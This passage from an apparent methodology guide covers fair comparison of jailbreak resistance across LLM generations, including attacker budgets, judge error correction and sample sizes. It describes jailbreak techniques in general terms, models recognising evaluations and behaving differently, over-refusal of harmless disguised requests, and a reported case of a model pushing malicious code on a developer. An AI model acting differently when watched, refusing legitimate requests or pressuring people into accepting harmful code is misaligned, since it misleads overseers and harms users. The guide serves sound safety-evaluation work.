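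The tester also has to decide what counts as the same tuning for two base models. Some recipes use a fixed set of examples, which anyone can reuse. Others train the model on its own answers, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did with the rejected answers in their preference pairs, so the same procedure produces different data for each base model. Either approach is reasonable, but the first tests a dataset and the second tests a method. Each combination of base model and recipe also needs several training runs, because Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using a single model for each often ranks them in the wrong order.

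### When the recipes are secret

Most developers don't publish their tuning recipes, so outside testers can't apply the old recipe to the new base model. They can still learn something from what is public.

| What the tester has | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| Two chat models | The later one gave fewer harmful responses in this test |
| Two chat models of the same size | The same, and size does not explain it |
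| The base models as well | How much all of post-training changed each model |
| A public recipe applied to both bases | How much the bases differ under that recipe |
| A version the developer trained without safety data | What the safety data did for that model |

Tuning both base models with the same public recipe is probably the most useful of these comparisons for an outsider. Suppose the released models differ by 30 points, but the two bases differ by only 5 after the same public tuning. Most of the gap then probably comes from post-training, unless the base interacts strongly with the developer's own tuning. Safety tuning may not be the only cause, since a later model may also refuse better because it follows instructions better.

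In a comparison between a base model and its chat version, the base model can look safe just by writing something irrelevant. Putting a few example conversations before each request, as Anthropic did in 2022, makes the comparison fairer.

A developer that doesn't want to publish its training recipe could still release a version of the model trained without the safety examples, or at least report how that version scored. This would often settle more than any amount of outside testing. Until then, a careful tester can write that the later model resisted these attacks better and that size doesn't explain the difference, but would need more evidence to write that the company's safety tuning improved.

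### Fix the conditions

Some settings should be identical for both models, but others, such as the chat template, should suit each model. The chat template is the set of hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A model can behave strangely with another model's template.

The system prompt should be the same for both models. The tester can run every prompt once without a system prompt and once with the same safety instruction, which shows whether a model responds safely without the instruction or only with it. In Meta's 2023 human evaluations, only some models had a safety instruction.

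Temperature is the main sampling setting, and higher values make the model's choice of each next word more random. Both models should have the same temperature and the same length limit for the final answer. A model that reasons first needs extra length for its reasoning, or it may reach the limit before it answers and look safe because it produced no answer.

Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Hosting companies often compress models to a lower precision to save memory, and the MLCommons benchmark used an 8-bit version of Qwen 2.5. Compression could weaken refusals or make answers less competent, so the models being compared should have the same precision.

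To test the tuning, the tester should run both models without filters. To see how the models would perform in a product, the tester can apply the same filter to both. In either case, downloading the weights is safer than relying on a hosting company. Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten chosen models because the hosting company changed its offerings shortly after they made their selection.

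### Choose harmful and harmless prompts

Prompts used to test for harmful answers have to ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published study of jailbreaks and found some that asked how to use adult dating apps or how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Counting answers to harmless prompts as unsafe penalises a model for being helpful. If a later model is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, it could then look less safe than an overcautious older model.

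Each harmful request should appear in both plain and disguised form, as in the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm.

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

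Testing with only the plain requests would have made the models look safe on violent crime. The unsafe rate was 1.56%, but that is just three of 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models). Maple and colleagues plan to enlarge this part of the test.

How testers select prompts also affects the rates. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts and tried them on 12 models. They kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, and favoured the ones that most models handled safely. Two people then picked the final requests from the top 75 for each type of harm. Models can both succeed and fail on the resulting set, but the average rate is a poor guide to how they handle harmful requests in general. In a comparison of two models, testers should not use either model's responses to select the prompts. If they kept only requests that the older model refused,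 that model would start with a perfect score and could only get worse.

At least some prompts should be newly written, since later models may have trained on the public ones.

The harmless prompts should include ordinary requests, borderline requests that sound dangerous, and harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. Without the disguised harmless requests, a tester can't tell a model that recognises harm from one that refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers may train models to do the latter, and they may test for it separately in future.

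### Set the attacker's budget

The tester should give the attacker the same number of attempts, the same number of conversation turns and the same computing time against both models. If the attack adapts to its target, the tester should run it separately on each model within those limits. An attack developed on only one of the models gives the other an unfair advantage.

This can happen by accident. One attack in the MLCommons benchmark used a Qwen 2.5 model to write its prompts, and Maple and colleagues discovered only after the test that the same model was among the eight they had tested. They had also used it to help choose the attack settings. They kept the model in the results and warned that the results might overstate its drop in safety under attack.

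The number of attempts can change a result completely. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The true figure can be much lower if successes cluster on certain requests, as they did in Arena's test, so the tester needs the results for each request. If c of n attempts at a request worked, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from those n would have worked is

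1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two successes in 100 attempts, the chance for ten attempts is about 19%. Averaging this over all the requests gives the success rate for an attacker with ten tries, and the tester can repeat the calculation for any budget up to 100 without sending more prompts.

In an experiment with Llama 2-Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the number of attempts matters. At each of 49 sampling settings, they sent the model 100 harmful requests, 49 times each. The success rate for one attempt stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures gave many requests a small chance of working that they had not had before, and 49 attempts were enough to produce a success.

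They also sent 160 plain requests to the smallest Llama 2-Chat model 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt worked for 83% of the requests. In the study that the requests came from, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a tester should always include simple repetition to see whether a clever attack does any better.

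For expert attackers, time is often a better measure of the attack budget than the number of attempts. A success rate after 100 attempts might not show a change like the one Davies described, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, if the attacks eventually succeeded against both models.

### Validate the judge

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving the same responses to eight automatic judges. They collected the responses by attacking Llama 2-Chat 7B and the later Llama 3 8B with 520 harmful requests plus an optimised string of characters. One researcher also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. The table shows the attack success rate according to that researcher and five of the judges.

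| Judge | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2-Chat according to the HarmBench classifier and less safe according to OpenAI's filter, while the researcher found little difference between them. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses and 5 of Llama 2-Chat's 22. Most of the Llama 3 responses it missed were misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's filter flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher considered harmless, and 32 of these seem to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

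The researcher's labels are one person's judgments and may be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that a programmer can judge whether code would work but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can create or reverse a measured difference between two generations of models.

When testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly passes. On average, the judge reports

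observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 20%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 17.6%.

The correction can also change the comparison between models. If the later model has an observed rate of 10% and the judge makes the same errors on it, its true rate is about 5.9%. The older model then gives harmful responses three times as often, rather than twice as often. But if the judge's specificity is 0.98 on the later model, perhaps because that model words its refusals more clearly, the true rate is about 9.1% and the ratio is again close to two. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

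Researchers also need to measure the judge's error rates on responses like those in the test. Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons judge against 859 human-labelled responses and found that it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of responses to disguised requests. The correction formula therefore gives an impossible true rate of −42%. The judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the check, so researchers can't use the error rates from the check to correct the published results.

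A judge's false alarms add up when the attacker has many attempts. If the judge has a specificity of 0.95, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A model that never gave a harmful response would seem to fail on almost every request. In a test with many attempts, a person or a second judge should check the apparent successes before they count.

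Labelling a random sample of responses is an inefficient way to measure a judge's sensitivity when few responses are harmful. If 10% are harmful, 300 labelled responses contain only about 30 harmful ones. A judge that flags 27 of these has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 97%. The tester can get a better estimate for the same work by labelling a larger share of the responses on which several judges disagree than of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full set. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 responses, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful.

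### Analyse the results

The number of prompts needed depends mainly on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Older model | Later model | Prompts per model |
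|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 15% | 10% | About 680 |
| 12% | 10% | About 3,800 |

The formula treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt and ignore the ones where the models agree. Suppose the results for 200 shared prompts are as follows.

| | Later model fails | Later model resists |
|---|---|---|
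| Older model fails | 15 | 25 |
| Older model resists | 5 | 155 |

The older model fails on 40 of the 200 prompts (20%) and the later one on 20 (10%). Their results differ on 30 prompts, and the later model does better on 25 of these. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000. The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 15 percentage points, compared with 3 to 17 if each model were tested on a different set of 200 prompts. When the models agree this often, about 110 shared prompts give the same power as 200 separate prompts per model.

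Prompts are often less independent than they seem. A tester who puts 20 requests into 10 templates has 200 prompts but only 20 requests. If two prompts with the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is

200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71

Adding more requests helps more than adding more templates. To get a confidence interval that doesn't understate the uncertainty, the tester can resample whole requests, each with all the prompts built from it, instead of single prompts. The tester also needs to resample whole templates if the conclusion is meant to cover jailbreaks outside the test.

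In the crossed example, testing each of the four models on 200 independent prompts would give a 95% interval of about 17 to 28 points for the effect of tuning and 2 to 13 points for the effect of the base model. The effect of tuning differed by 1 point between the two bases, and that difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The test would therefore be large enough to show that tuning mattered, but not to show that it worked equally well on both bases. These margins also leave out random variation between training runs, which can be measured only by training more models.

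### Models that recognise a test

A later model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. If it refuses harmful requests only in the test, the comparison will show an improvement from safety tuning that doesn't exist in ordinary use. Older models are less likely to change their behaviour in this way, so the error would usually favour the later model.

Some recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's account of the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That test did not measure jailbreak resistance and Mythos is a closed model, so the figure can't be applied to open models facing harmful prompts.

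How often a model notices a test is also different from how much noticing changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this awareness affected a choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

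XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to accept malicious code. Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized the test.

When a harmful prompt looks like a test, a model might refuse more often because the prompt appears to be graded, or comply more often because no real person appears to be at risk. A tester can estimate the effect by comparing refusal rates on two versions of each request, one that looks like a benchmark item and one that looks like a message from a real user.

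| | Looks like a test | Looks like real use |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 42% |
| Later model | 10% | 19% |

The later model is 30 points better on the prompts that look like a test, but only 23 points better on the realistic ones. Recognition of the test could explain this 7-point difference, though the realistic details may also have made the requests more persuasive to the later model. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning and, with open weights, in its internal activity. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

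### Old models that fail through incompetence

An older model can also look safe because it doesn't understand the attack. Wan and colleagues describe a model that agreed to a request about making a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce, which was harmless for reasons unrelated to safety tuning.

When a request is disguised, a model has to work out what the user wants before it can help or refuse, so it is more likely to give a harmless answer because it misunderstood. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks that relied on encoding or unusual characters were among the least effective, and Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode them. Role-play and template attacks, which need no decoding, had the highest average success rate, at 35.7%.

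The disguised harmless requests help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a tester puts harmful and harmless requests into the same disguises and gets these results.

| | Older model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered correctly | 30% | 95% |
| Harmful requests that drew a harmful response | 12% | 19% |
| Second row divided by first | 40% | 20% |

The later model gives harmful responses to the disguised requests more often than the older model, even though its safety tuning seems to be better. The older model understands only about 30% of these requests, but it helps with 40% of those it understands, while the later model helps with only about 20%. Both rates are worth reporting because the raw rate measures how often an attacker using these disguises would succeed, and the rate among understood requests better reflects the safety tuning.

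Dividing a model's answer rate on harmful requests by its rate on harmless ones assumes that it understands both equally well, and that it fails on harmless requests only because it doesn't understand them. The second assumption is false for a model trained to refuse anything in a jailbreak format. Such a model would answer few harmless requests, and dividing by that low rate would make it look less safe than it is. The tester should therefore count refusals and misunderstandings separately. Where there is no control with harmless requests, adjusting for general capability across many models is a rough substitute.

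The same ambiguity affects the three models in the MLCommons benchmark that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the requests or recognised the jailbreaks, or whether the judge had failed to decode their answers.

### Report the comparison

Testers should publish their planned analysis before running the test, so that readers know they did not pick the comparison from many after seeing the results. Wan and colleagues recommend that reports state the definition of harm, how the researchers chose and checked the judge, and the judge's exact prompt, version and cutoff. They suggest using more than one judge to see whether the conclusion holds. The cutoff can matter as much as the judge. Based on one judge's scores, they found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted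 scores of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

Researchers should record the prompt, response, settings and label for every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that errors in published comparisons are often impossible to correct because the original researchers kept only totals.

Like Gray Swan, Maple and colleagues withheld their attack prompts, but they keep the full records for approved auditors. They also withheld each model's results by type of harm because they could not yet give reliable margins of error. To compare model generations, a tester could publish half of the prompts and keep the other half for the next release.

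The headline claim should be no stronger than the design supports. For the crossed example, the claim could be that the new tuning lowered the success rate of single attempts by 22.5 percentage points, averaged over two base models, with a 95% interval of 17 to 28 points that does not account for random variation in training.
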